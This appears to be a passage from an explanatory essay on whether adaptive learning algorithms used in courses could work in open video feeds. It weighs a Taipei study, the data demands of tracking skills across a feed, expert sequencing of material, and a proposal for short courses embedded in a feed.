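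A simpler explanation for the gain is that the adaptive group got harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue against this with data from a pilot study, in which problem difficulty had no significant effect on exam scores. But that analysis covered only 28 students, and its best estimate was that harder problems helped. A third group given harder problems in a fixed order would have shown how much of the gain came from adapting to each student.

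In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Chung says a chatbot that waits for questions isn't enough because "you often don't know what question to ask". Defenders of video feeds raise the same difficulty about search. The Taipei system deals with it by choosing the student's next problem, within a subject the student has already decided to learn.

### Why an open feed is harder

Each of these systems gets frequent evidence about the same skill because the pupil keeps answering questions of the same type. A feed usually shows a video once, without asking any questions. Suppose a feed asked one question after each video and had 10,000 topics, as Google's 2021 system did. Collecting eight answers per topic would take 80,000 questions. A person who watches 90 videos a day would need almost two and a half years to answer them, and would have forgotten much of the early material by then. The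 feed could fill the gaps with answers from similar viewers, but those are weaker evidence of what this viewer has learned.

In a course, people also decide the order of the material, which nobody has done for billions of videos. The expert in Bordeaux drew the map of exercises, and every student in the Taipei course took the same ten modules in the same order. The algorithms only chose the type or difficulty of the next exercise within those limits. The review's results suggest that this division of work is sensible, since algorithms did poorly when they had to order topics that depend on one another.

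An algorithm doesn't always need to know which skills each exercise teaches. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a system that learned to assign activities in an online course without skill labels. It compared well with two simpler methods when judged on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout together. But the course had a limited set of activities and a way to measure learning.

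Learners in a course also have a reason to stay when the work gets difficult. The French children played during school time, and the Taipei students wanted a certificate. Someone watching a feed can swipe past a hard question, and a platform that measures success by watch time would count showing it as a mistake.

A platform could avoid most of these problems by offering a small course inside the feed. For Ruth, who likes bridge videos, a physics teacher could choose a dozen clips that lead from natural frequency to resonance and damping, with several questions on each idea. An algorithm could then decide whether she needs an easier or harder question. The ordinary feed would still have to interest her in the first clip, and the platform would have to accept that she might watch fewer videos that evening.
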